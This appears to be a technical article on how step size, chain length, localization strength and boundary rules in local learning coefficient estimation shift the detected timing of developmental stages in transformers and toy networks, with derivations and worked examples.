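# How Settings Tuned on Toy Models Affect the Detection of Training Stages

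## Stage detectors, their settings and what stable timing means

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Progress is often uneven. A language model may first learn which words tend to follow which, then change little for a while, and then learn within a few thousand steps to reuse a phrase from earlier in the same text. To find when such changes happen, researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They compute a number at each checkpoint and look for the training steps at which the resulting curve turns, levels off or jumps. Those steps are stage boundaries, where one period of development ends and the next begins. A stage detector consists of the number and the rule used to find boundaries in its curve.

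Both parts have settings. Researchers usually choose them on small models they already understand, then apply the same detector to models whose stages are unknown. A boundary found this way is evidence about the model only if another reasonable choice of settings would have put it at nearly the same step.

### The stages of a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text from the Pile, a large public collection. The model had two layers and 3,355,016 parameters, and they trained it for 50,000 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and did most of their analysis on every tenth checkpoint. They tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures roughly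 how many directions in parameter space the loss, the model's average prediction error, constrains. They placed a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, which gave five stages, LM1 to LM5.

In LM1, from step 0 to about 900, the model learns bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow the current one regardless of earlier tokens. Near step 900, its predictions come within 0.3 nats (a unit of information) of the best score that bigram frequencies allow. In LM2, which runs to about step 6,500, the model starts to use the position of each token and learns common sequences of three and four tokens. Hoogland and colleagues checked whether the model used position by deleting the position information, which made almost no difference before step 900 but hurt predictions afterwards.

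The induction circuit forms during LM3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500) and LM4 (steps 8,500 to 17,000). Two attention heads (components that move information between positions) in the first layer start attending to the preceding token. Two heads in the second layer then start attending to an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model repeat what followed it. For example, the model gets better at completing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance in the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The team found no significant change in behaviour or structure during LM5, the remaining 33,000 steps.

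The stage boundaries match changes in the model's mechanisms only loosely. The scores of the previous-token heads rise through both LM3 and LM4, and the heads that later form the circuit begin to share information in LM2, before any measurable effect on attention patterns or output. When Hoogland and colleagues trained the model from five random starts, LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, but LM5 split into further stages in three of the runs. The early boundaries are therefore fairly repeatable for this model with this detector. Because all five runs used the same method, they don't show how much the boundaries depend on the detector.

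### Four steps, each with settings

A detector of this kind is a pipeline, and an error at one step passes to the next.

| Step | Choice for the two-layer language model | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs | Batches of 100 sequences from a separate part of the Pile | Source and number of inputs; whether every checkpoint gets the same ones |
| Compute a statistic at each checkpoint | LLC, from 20 random walks of 200 steps each | Step size, localization strength, inverse temperature, number and length of walks |
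| Smooth the curve | A Gaussian process, which fits a flexible smooth line | Amount of smoothing; spacing of the checkpoints |
| Apply a boundary rule | Mark places where the slope is zero or close to it | Tolerance for "close"; in other detectors a threshold, a penalty per boundary or a minimum stage length |

Hoogland and colleagues say their boundaries are sensitive to four choices: checkpoint spacing, smoothing, the use of plain or logarithmic training time, and the tolerance. All four are applied to a finished LLC curve, whereas the inputs and sampler settings affect the shape of the curve itself at an earlier step.

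Other detectors fill the same four slots differently. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses the gap in predictability between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as its statistic, and passes it to standard changepoint algorithms, which search a series for places where its statistical behaviour shifts. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies a changepoint algorithm to 19 checkpoints from each of two models in Pythia, a family of language models with public training histories. It reports a boundary at step 256 in the model with 410 million parameters and none in the model with 1.4 billion. This result alone doesn't show whether the larger model develops more smoothly or whether 19 checkpoints and a minimum segment of three are too coarse to reveal a boundary.

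### Why researchers tune on toy models

No one can calculate the true local learning coefficient (LLC) of a transformer with three million parameters, and its induction heads don't form at a step set by the experimenter. A toy testbed provides ground truth for one of the two, either a known LLC or a known time at which a change occurs.

Known coefficients come mostly from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row with no nonlinear steps. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the loss around the network's solutions has a complicated shape. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method of estimating the LLC in *The Local Learning Coefficient* and based their tuning advice largely on deep linear networks. Some of these had 100 million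 parameters, so "toy" here refers to the simplicity of the task more than to size. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the network's best solutions, which may be lower than the coefficient at the solution being tested. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) solved this problem in *From Global to Local* by constructing solutions whose own coefficient they could compute exactly. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) makes routine use of known coefficients, testing a range of sampler settings on a deep linear network and keeping those whose estimates match the known LLC.

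Researchers can know when a change in training begins by causing it themselves. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) froze layers, deleted weights or cut the learning rate of a small image classifier at a chosen step, and fitted an alarm threshold to the drop in their statistic. When they applied the same threshold to ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, it detected every freeze within the scoring period but none of the deletions or learning-rate cuts. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) also scores alarms by their delay from a known onset.

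Neither kind of testbed matches the intended use very well. A deep linear network with a known coefficient tests the estimate at a finished solution, but a stage detector compares unfinished ones. A freeze tests timing, but it happens in a single step, while the induction circuit took more than ten thousand steps.

### What the learning coefficient measures

Lau and colleagues define the LLC through a volume. Let w* be a setting of the parameters at which the loss L has a local minimum. Collect all nearby settings whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than some tolerance δ, and call the volume they fill V(δ). As δ shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, approximately as a power of δ:

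V(δ) ∝ δ^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases a logarithmic factor multiplies the power.)

For example, if a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below δ when w lies between −√δ and √δ. That interval has length 2δ^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2δ^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Dividing δ by 10,000 makes the interval 100 times shorter in the first case and 10 times shorter in the second. If the loss does not depend on w, every value of w near 0 meets the condition, the length stays the same however small δ becomes, and λ is 0.

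When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions to the LLC add. For w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, the LLC is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If each of a model's d parameters contributed a w² term, the LLC would be d/2, or about 1.68 million for the two-layer language model. Each flatter or unused direction lowers the LLC, and mathematicians call a minimum with many such directions degenerate. The steepness of a quadratic direction doesn't affect the LLC. Changing the loss from w² to 100w² shortens the interval by a constant factor but leaves the exponent at 1/2. Real networks also contain products of weights, whose contributions can't be added in this way. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, less than the 3/4 that adding 1/2 and 1/4 would give.

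### From the definition to a sampler

Measuring volumes directly is hopeless in three million dimensions. The estimator of Lau and colleagues draws random parameter settings near the checkpoint and records how much higher their loss is. The draws should follow the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² }

which favours settings with low loss that lie close to w*. Here n is the number of data points and β the inverse temperature. Only their product nβ matters, and it sets the weight of the loss in the distribution: the larger nβ is, the more closely the draws keep to low-loss regions. The localization strength γ sets the pull towards the checkpoint. Writing E[L(w)] for the average loss over the draws, the estimate is

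λ̂ = nβ ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

A short calculation shows why this recovers the exponents above. Suppose there is one weight with loss w^k, where k is 2 or 4, and no pull. By integration by parts, the average of k·nβ·w^k under the density exp(−nβ w^k) is exactly 1. The estimate is the average of nβ·w^k, so it equals 1/k, which is one half for w² and one quarter for w⁴.

An unused direction does not affect the loss, so without the pull the draws could drift along it indefinitely. With the pull, each weight in such a direction spreads around its starting value with a standard deviation of 1/√γ. Hoogland and colleagues used γ = 100 for the two-layer model, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1. Whether that is a large spread depends on the size of the weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found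 that in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the standard localization let draws move each weight by several times its own magnitude, enough to change the model's predictions.

The usual way to produce the draws is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk that starts at the checkpoint. Published versions of its update differ in signs and factors, so it is safest to derive it. Langevin's method samples a distribution p by moving a little way up the slope of log p and adding random noise:

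w ← w + (ε/2) ∇log p(w) + noise of variance ε

The step size ε governs both the drift and the noise. For the distribution above, the slope of log p is −nβ∇L(w) − γ(w − w*), and substitution gives

w ← w − (ε/2) [ nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + noise of variance ε

SGLD estimates the exact gradient ∇L from a small batch of data, so each step takes less computation. The first term in the brackets moves the walk toward lower loss, the second pulls it back toward the checkpoint, and the noise keeps it exploring. In the language-model experiment, ε was 0.001, so the noise moved each weight by about 0.03 per step.

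Hitchcock and Hoogland print exactly this update. Lau and colleagues correctly put a plus sign before the gradient, because theirs is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is minus the loss. The update in the paper of Hoogland and colleagues lacks the minus sign and has γ/2 where the derivation gives γ. Without the minus sign, the update would climb the loss and push the walk away from the checkpoint, so the omission is presumably a slip of notation. The wrong factor is easier to miss, because code with γ/2 would run without errors but spread the draws √2 times as widely. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, pairs a step size η with noise of variance 2η. Cai's η is therefore half of ε, and copying a step size from one convention to the other without converting it makes it wrong by a factor of two.

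The definition of the LLC also assumes that w* is a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The walk can then find lower loss than it started with, which can make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report stable estimates throughout training once the localization is strong enough. They consider it an open question why the procedure works at such checkpoints.

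In their experiments, the one-layer and two-layer versions of the language model both begin to use position information and common token sequences at step 900. That step is the first LLC boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, because the one-layer model's estimated LLC also drops between steps 400 and 900. The team did not investigate this drop closely. The extra boundary could come from the smaller model or from its sampler settings, which were ε = 0.003 and γ = 300, compared with ε = 0.001 and γ = 100 for the two-layer model. The obvious check would be to run each model with the other's settings.

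### Errors in value, in order and in time

An LLC estimate can have the wrong value, rank two checkpoints in the wrong order, or put a stage boundary at the wrong step. Testbeds with known coefficients mostly measure errors in the value, but users of stage detectors care about errors in the boundary's timing.

Hitchcock and Hoogland measure accuracy and ordering separately. Their relative error compares an estimate with the true coefficient, and their order preservation rate is the share of pairs of estimates that are in the right order. Estimates can be well ordered without being accurate. The two samplers that did best in their tests, both variants of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight, achieved good ordering at smaller step sizes than good accuracy.

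If the estimates order the checkpoints perfectly, their curve peaks at the right checkpoint, but a good, imperfect ordering can still put the peak at the wrong one. Suppose the true values of 101 checkpoints trace a symmetric arch that peaks at number 50, and the estimates trace the same arch with its peak at number 55. About nine in ten pairs of checkpoints are still in the right order. The misordered pairs have nearly equal values and lie on opposite sides of the peak, and the peak's location depends on the order of these pairs.

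To see how an error in value becomes an error in time, let y(t) be the true curve at training step t and b(t) the error of the estimate at that step. The detector receives y(t) + b(t). At the true peak t₀ the slope y′ is zero. The detector finds its peak a little way off, at t₀ + Δt, where y′ + b′ is zero. Close to the peak, y′(t₀ + Δt) is approximately y″(t₀)·Δt, and solving for the shift gives

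Δt ≈ −b′(t₀) / y″(t₀)

If b is constant, b′ is zero and the peak doesn't move. For example, an LLC curve that is too high by 50 everywhere peaks at the same times as the true one. If b changes during training, the peak shifts. Because y″ is negative at a maximum, the shift is later when b is increasing and earlier when b is decreasing.

The same error shifts a broad peak further than a narrow one because the curvature is in the denominator. If the true curve falls by one unit within 100 steps on either side of its peak, and the error grows by one unit per 1,000 steps, then y″ is −0.0002, b′ is 0.001, and the peak moves by 5 steps. If the curve instead takes 1,000 steps to fall by one unit, y″ is −0.000002 and the same error moves the peak by 500 steps, a hundred times as far for a peak ten times as wide. For the shift to grow only tenfold, to 50 steps, the error would also have to grow ten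 times more slowly.

Two results give good reason to expect b to change during training. Cai shows that for a linear loss with gradient g, the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With the two-layer language model's settings, where nβ is about 21.7 and γ is 100, this is about −4.7‖g‖². If the squared gradient fell from 1 to 0.25 during training, the estimate would rise by about 3.5 even though the loss had not become more curved in any direction. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that in deep linear networks, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical solutions but estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones. If transformers behave the same way, the error grows whenever training makes a network more degenerate, as seems to happen in LM3.

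The formula breaks down where y″ is zero, such as where a rising curve levels off for a moment before rising again. An error with a slight upward slope lifts the slope of the estimate above zero everywhere, and the boundary disappears unless the rule accepts near-zero slopes. An error with a slight downward slope turns the level spot into a small peak followed by a small trough, and the detector reports two boundaries instead of one.

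Rules that wait for a curve to cross a threshold behave differently. Suppose the curve crosses the threshold c at some step, and someone raises the threshold by Δc. The curve has to climb by a further Δc, which at slope y′ takes

Δt ≈ Δc / y′

steps. A constant error b has the same effect as lowering the threshold by b, so it shifts the crossing by −b/y′. An error that leaves every peak in place can therefore still move every crossing, and a sampler setting that is safe with one boundary rule may be unsafe with another.

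### Timing error in steps and in widths

If a statistic rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 100 training steps, its slope is 0.01 per step. A detector might place a stage boundary at the step where the statistic passes 0.5. Raising that threshold to 0.6 moves the boundary by 0.1/0.01 = 10 steps. In a larger model, the same rise might take 10,000 steps. The slope is then 0.0001 per step, and the same change of threshold moves the boundary by 1,000 steps. In both models, the shift is a tenth of the length of the rise.

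Timing error should therefore be reported in two ways. The absolute error is the number of steps between the reported boundary and a reference time, and the relative error is that number divided by the width of the transition. Researchers need the absolute error to find out which data the model was reading when it changed, or to decide which checkpoint to examine. They need the relative error to compare detectors across models that learn at different speeds, because a tolerance of 10 steps is quite generous for the toy model but far too strict for the slow one. However, a relative tolerance can allow a large absolute error. A tenth of the slow model's transition width is 1,000 steps, which is longer than all of LM1 and half as long as LM3.

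A straight ramp has a clear beginning and end, but an S-shaped curve approaches both levels gradually, so its width has to be measured between two chosen points, such as 10 and 90 per cent of the rise. On the standard logistic curve, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 shifts the boundary by 9 per cent of that width, close to the figure for the ramp. Moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 shifts the boundary by 18 per cent, because the curve is flatter there.

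A useful definition of stable timing requires that, over a stated range of settings, the detector reports the same boundaries and each boundary moves by no more than a stated fraction of the transition's width. The first condition is needed because a boundary that disappears has no timing error to measure, so the average error over the remaining boundaries can be small even when the detector has lost some.

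Measuring timing error, unlike measuring stability, also requires a reference time for the event being detected. In the smaller Pythia model of *The Ignition Index*, the boundary is at step 256, while induction heads form at around step 2,000. The timing error is large if the boundary was meant to date the induction heads, but there is no error if the statistic responds to something else that happens at step 256.

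## Sampler step size and chain length

Lau and colleagues consider the step size ε the most important setting for an accurate LLC estimate. If the steps are too small, the random walk doesn't reach its long-run distribution in the number of steps allowed, and the estimate largely reflects where the walk began. If they are too large, each step overshoots, the draws spread too widely, and the estimate is too high or diverges. The size of these errors depends on how steep the loss is around the checkpoint. Steepness can change during training, so the error from a fixed step size can change too, which moves stage boundaries.

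### The exact bias on a quadratic loss

Take a single weight u with loss u², whose LLC is 1/2. The gradient is 2u. Without the pull toward the checkpoint, the SGLD update is

u ← u − (ε/2)·nβ·2u + noise of variance ε

Writing a for ε·nβ/2 shortens this to

u ← (1 − 2a)u + noise of variance ε

In the long run the variance V of u is the same after a step as before it, so V = (1 − 2a)²V + ε, which gives V = ε/[4a(1 − a)]. The estimate is nβ times the average of u², or nβ·V. Since nβ·ε equals 2a,

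λ̂ = 1/[2(1 − a)]

A perfect sampler would return 1/2. The finite step multiplies this by 1/(1 − a), giving an estimate of 0.526 at a = 0.05 and 0.556 at a = 0.10. The variance converges only if 1 − 2a lies between −1 and 1, so a must be below 1.

Cai derives the same result in a different notation, with η for ε/2, t for nβ and 1/h² for γ, so that a is ηt. Cai also simulated the walk with nβ = 10,000, which makes ε 0.00001 at a = 0.05. Over five runs, the average estimates were 0.5275 (± 0.0061) at a = 0.05 and 0.5549 (± 0.0040) at a = 0.10, which agree well with the formula. The simulation included a pull toward the checkpoint, but it was too weak to change the predictions when rounded to four decimal places.

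### An apparent stage from sharpening alone

Now let the loss be c·u², where c sets the curvature. The LLC is still 1/2, because curvature does not affect it. The gradient is 2cu, so a becomes c·ε·nβ/2, and the formula for the estimate is otherwise unchanged. Suppose a researcher chooses ε so that a is 0.05 when c is 1, then keeps ε fixed as training increases c.

| Curvature c | a | Estimated LLC | True LLC |
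|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.526 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 2.000 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.00 | grows without limit | 0.5 |

If c rises from 1 to 10 between training steps 4,000 and 5,000 and then stays at 10, the estimated LLC is flat at first, nearly doubles over those steps, and then flattens again. A plateau rule would classify those steps as a developmental stage, even though the true LLC never changed.

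Sharpening can also shift a real peak. The error of the estimate is a/[2(1 − a)], which grows during training at a rate of a′/[2(1 − a)²], where a′ is the growth rate of a. For the same a′, the error grows 3.6 times as fast at a = 0.5 as at a = 0.05, and it moves a peak of given curvature 3.6 times as far. A step size that looks harmless early in training may therefore distort the timing of a later stage.

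Repeating the measurement with half the step size and twice as many steps takes fairly little compute and tests whether a rise in the LLC is real. A real rise would keep most of its height, whereas the false rise in the example shrinks from 0.47 to 0.15.

### Chains that are too short

The same one-weight example shows what happens when steps are too small. If the walk starts at the minimum, its expected loss after m steps has reached a fraction

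1 − (1 − 2a)^(2m)

of its long-run value. At a = 0.05 this is 88 per cent after 10 steps and 98.5 per cent after 20. At a = 0.001 it is only 55 per cent after 200 steps, and the average over those 200 steps is 31 per cent. An estimate from the whole chain would be about 0.16 instead of 0.5.

A network's steepest direction limits the step size, and its flattest directions determine how many steps the walk needs. If a is 0.05 in the steepest direction, a direction 100 times flatter has an a of 0.0005 and would contribute only about 0.09 to an estimate from 200 steps. The pull toward the checkpoint reduces the number of steps needed. With the settings for the two-layer language model (ε = 0.001, γ = 100), the pull alone reduces the influence of the starting point by 5 per cent per step, so 200 steps are probably enough, though the pull also affects the estimate.

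Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the loss of the draws stops rising, and discarding all draws before that point. They warn that if the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be seriously low. In their tests on deep linear networks, they kept only the last 10 per cent of each chain.

Both failures appear in Cai's experiment with the loss u²v², which also has an LLC of 1/2. Even a perfect sampler would return 0.43 at Cai's settings, because the estimate approaches 1/2 very slowly as nβ grows. Cai ran each chain for 100,000 steps and discarded the first 30 per cent.

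| a | Average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The smallest step gave an estimate that was far too high, probably because the walk began at u = v = 0.2, where the loss times nβ is 16, and had not come down by the end. Cai subtracted the known minimum loss from the average. The usual estimator subtracts the loss at the starting point, so it would return roughly zero for a walk that has barely moved.

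Agreement with a known coefficient is not enough to show that a step size is sound. In this table, a = 0.5 gives the value closest to the true coefficient of 1/2, at 0.52, but only because the overshoot from large steps happens to cancel the shortfall from finite nβ. A second statistic from the same runs, which uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean, came to 3.1 with a spread of 4.9, a clear sign that the walks were unstable. Cai chose a = 0.05 because the runs agreed best with one another there.

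Reducing the step size also adds noise unless the chain gets longer, because successive draws become more alike. For the loss u² at a = 0.05, the 70,000 draws that Cai kept carry about as much information as 7,300 independent ones. At a = 0.005, they would carry only as much as 700. The bias would fall from 0.026 to 0.003, but the expected spread between runs would rise from about 0.009 to 0.027. A smaller step can therefore be worse for dating stages, because noise adds false peaks, whereas a constant bias doesn't move any peaks.

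### Negative estimates in the toy model of superposition

The step-size problem came up in an early study of stages in training. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Their network compressed six inputs, only one of them active at a time, into two numbers. Its weights for each input form an arrow in the plane, and at many of the places where training stalls, the tips of the longest arrows form a square, a regular pentagon or a regular hexagon. During training the loss stays level near one such arrangement and then drops abruptly as the network moves to another.

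This made the model a useful testbed, because Chen and colleagues could calculate the LLC of some arrangements exactly, such as 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. They couldn't predict which arrangements a given training run would visit, so they used the same sampler settings at every checkpoint (ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps). At the most degenerate arrangements the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. The loss traces showed that this happened because the walk had moved from the arrangement under study to another with lower loss.

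To check the estimates, the team then tuned the step size by hand for each group of three arrangements with similar loss. The values ran from 0.0000005 for the arrangements with the highest loss to 0.00005 for the pentagon and hexagon. They ran ten chains of 10,000 steps per arrangement and discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the draws had a lower loss than the starting point. The estimates were now zero or above, and close to the theoretical values where these were available: 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.0 for the hexagon, and 9.9 for a variant of the pentagon with a true value of 8.5. All three are somewhat higher than theory predicts. Discarding chains would raise the estimates, because it removes the chains with the lowest ones, and a finite step size would also raise them.

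The improvement can't be attributed to the step size alone, because the team also weakened the pull tenfold, lengthened the chains and used a larger dataset. The smaller steps may also have helped partly by keeping the walk close to its starting point. If nothing constrains a weight, noise alone spreads it by √(ε × number of steps), which is 0.7 with the original settings and 0.07 with the smallest tuned step size.

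A stage detector can't use this remedy, because choosing a step size for each arrangement requires knowing which arrangement the network is near, and that is what the detector is meant to determine. Changing the step size at a suspected boundary would also make the estimate jump there even if the network hadn't changed. However, Chen and colleagues found that the uniform settings ranked the arrangements correctly despite the negative values. A rule based on jumps might therefore still have detected the transitions, although the heights of the jumps were wrong.

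### Acceptance probabilities as a warning

Lau and colleagues tuned the step size ε separately for each order of magnitude of deep linear network size. It fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks of about a thousand parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those of 100 million, while the number of steps rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Although ε fell 25-fold, the product ε·nβ, which governs the bias, fell only threefold because they used ten times as much data for the larger networks, which raised nβ.

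For models with no known coefficient, they recommend a diagnostic borrowed from an older sampling method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). A perfect Langevin process in its long-run state moves from a point x to a point x′ as often as from x′ to x. Finite steps upset this balance. MALA restores it by accepting each proposed move with probability

min{ 1, p(x′)·q(x|x′) / [p(x)·q(x′|x)] }

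and otherwise staying put. Here p is the distribution to sample and q(x′|x) is the probability density of proposing x′ from x. Rejecting moves in this way is inefficient when each step uses only a small batch of data. Lau and colleagues therefore accept every move but calculate the probability on a fraction of the steps, such as one in twenty, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95.

Their instructions for adjusting the step size are backwards. The step should be smaller when acceptance is too low and larger when it is too high, because larger steps lower acceptance. Their formula for q also assumes noise of variance 2ε, so it needs ε/2 in place of ε for the SGLD update above.

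The same acceptance probability can also correspond to very different errors. In the one-weight example with loss u², the average acceptance is 0.99 at a = 0.05 and about 0.92 at a = 0.25. An acceptance of 0.92 is inside the recommended range, yet the LLC estimate is 33 per cent too high. In a network with a million equally curved directions, the acceptance probability combines small imbalances from all of them, so an acceptance of 0.92 requires a to be about 0.002, and the estimate is only 0.2 per cent too high. An acceptance target that works well for a large network can therefore be much too lenient for a toy model.

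When Lau and colleagues used the same step size for all their networks of similar size, the average acceptance varied widely across them, with a tail of low values. They attribute this to differences in the local shape of the loss, both between models and between regions of the same model's parameter space. Checkpoints from a single training run could differ in the same way.

They nevertheless used one setting for every checkpoint when they tracked the LLC of ResNet-18 during training, so that the estimates would be comparable. They chose this setting in a calibration run and removed negative or diverging estimates by hand. Such estimates were rare and mainly widened the error bars. Their timing would also matter for dating stages, because if they were concentrated around one period of training, that period would have the fewest usable estimates.

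*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compared SGLD with full MALA on a network with two hidden layers of twenty units. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is good evidence that small batches and overshooting caused little error at the step size used, 0.00001. It is weaker evidence that the step size was large enough, because both methods used the same one and, if it was too small, would have explored too little in much the same way.

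### Five samplers on networks with known coefficients

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested how much the choice of sampler matters. Using deep linear networks from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, they compared plain SGLD with four variants:

- RMSPropSGLD gives each weight its own step size, as the RMSProp training algorithm does.
- AdamSGLD does the same and also averages recent gradients, as the Adam training algorithm does.
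- SGHMC gives the walk momentum, which friction gradually removes.
- SGNHT also uses momentum, but adjusts the friction as it goes.

They ran each sampler for 50,000 steps over a range of step sizes and kept the last tenth of the draws. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. But on networks of about 10 million parameters, a large share of the plain SGLD runs at those step sizes failed to return a number. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters and narrower at 100 million than at 10 million, so the ranking may depend on scale.

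The two adaptive samplers divide the step size for each weight by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradient. They therefore take smaller steps in steep directions, where gradients are larger, and larger steps in flat directions, which take less time to explore as a result. In the one-weight example, adaptation greatly reduces the false stage but doesn't remove it. When the curvature rises tenfold, the draws move closer to the minimum, so the typical gradient grows only by about √10. The step size shrinks by roughly the same factor, so a rises from 0.05 to about 0.15 instead of 0.5, and the estimate rises from 0.53 to 0.59 instead of 1.0. This calculation assumes exact gradients. With small batches, v includes batch noise, and how much adaptation helps depends on whether that noise grows with the curvature.

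Another practical advantage of RMSPropSGLD is that its failures are easy to notice. Above a certain step size, its estimates exceed the largest possible LLC, half the number of parameters, by orders of magnitude, while AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually and its loss traces show no obvious sign of this.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also stress that no theorem explains why any of these samplers work so well. Existing guarantees for SGLD assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly away from the minimum, which is false for deep linear networks. For example, the loss w⁴ has gradient 4w³, and once |w| exceeds 1/√(ε·nβ), each step overshoots to a point further out on the other side. Whatever the step size, the chain diverges if it gets far enough from the minimum, and a longer chain has more chances to get that far. In practice, this threshold may be well outside the range the chain usually explores.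 With ε = 0.00001 and nβ = 10,000, it is about 3.2, while the draws almost never go beyond 0.2.

### What accuracy at fixed points implies for timing

Accuracy at individual checkpoints does limit how far a peak can move. Suppose every estimate is within E of the true LLC, and the true curve near its peak has second derivative y″. An estimated peak can appear at a distance Δt only if the true curve has fallen by no more than 2E there, so

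|Δt| ≤ 2√(E/|y″|)

For a broad peak that falls by one unit over 1,000 training steps, y″ is −0.000002. An error of up to 0.1 could move the peak by as much as 450 steps, and an error of up to 1 by as much as 1,400. Because of the square root, cutting the possible shift tenfold requires estimates a hundred times as accurate. The limit applies only to peaks, not to level spots on a rising curve.

Shifts may be much smaller than this limit if the error stays nearly constant during training, but the benchmark gives some reason to doubt that it does, even for the better samplers. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated the LLC at typical solutions but much less, if at all, at the most degenerate ones. Like plain SGLD, these adaptive samplers have an error that depends on how degenerate the solution is.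 Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates.

Their experiment closest to a stage detector's actual use involved a transformer with four layers of attention heads, trained for 75,000 steps on text from the Pile. They estimated the LLC of individual heads throughout training, using four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. For the head whose results they show, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves across more of these step sizes than plain SGLD did. Plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate values without any warning sign. The consistency of RMSPropSGLD is encouraging for stable timing, but they did not derive stage boundaries from the curves. The true LLC of an attention head is also unknown, so curves that agree across step sizes could still share an error that puts a peak at the wrong checkpoint.

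## Localization strength and inverse temperature

The step size ε affects how faithfully the random walk samples its target distribution. The localization strength γ and the inverse temperature nβ define that target, so changing either one changes the LLC estimate even when sampling is perfect. Together they determine which features of the loss a stage detector's curve reflects, and some choices turn a fall in the LLC into a rise.

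### A pull that is too weak or too strong

The draws favour parameter settings where nβL(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² is small. Suppose another solution lies at distance D from the checkpoint, and its loss is lower by Δ. Moving there lowers the first term by nβΔ and raises the second by γD²/2. If both solutions have similar surroundings, the draws prefer the other one when

D < √(2nβΔ/γ)

With the settings for the two-layer language model (nβ = 21.7, γ = 100), a solution whose loss is lower by 0.1 attracts the draws if it is at most 0.21 away. With γ = 1, that distance increases to 2.1. The walk may still not reach the solution in the allowed number of steps if a region of high loss lies in between.

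Such an escape lowers the estimate and can make it negative, as in the autoencoder of Chen and colleagues. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns networks trained to satisfy physical equations, a negative estimate counts as evidence that the checkpoint is not a true minimum. (That paper uses γ for the radius of the sampled region, so a larger γ there means a looser pull.)

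Hoogland and colleagues check for escaped chains by plotting each chain's running estimate against the number of steps. Their rule of thumb is to make γ as small as possible without letting chains escape, and β as large as possible up to its theoretical value of 1/log n. They tuned their settings at the final checkpoint and then checked them at some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can give divergent estimates earlier.

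If the pull is too strong, the draws stay so close to the checkpoint that the loss hardly affects them. Cai varied the allowed spread, 1/√γ, for the loss u²v², with the pull centred on u = v = 0.2. The nearest points with zero loss are 0.2 away. At a spread of 0.05, few draws get that far, and the estimate was 1.73, more than three times the true coefficient of 1/2. It fell to 0.49 at a spread of 0.1 and 0.33 at 0.2, then levelled off just below 0.4 from a spread of 1 upwards. A researcher who tuned γ to match the known coefficient would therefore choose a spread near 0.1, where a small change in γ changes the estimate a lot.

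The measured estimate levelled off at 0.394 for spreads of 10, 20 and 50, whereas Cai's formula for a perfect sampler implies that it should keep rising slowly, to about 0.46 at a spread of 50. This is probably because an unconstrained weight drifts only about 1 unit in Cai's 100,000 steps, so it never moves far enough for the pull at these spreads to affect it.

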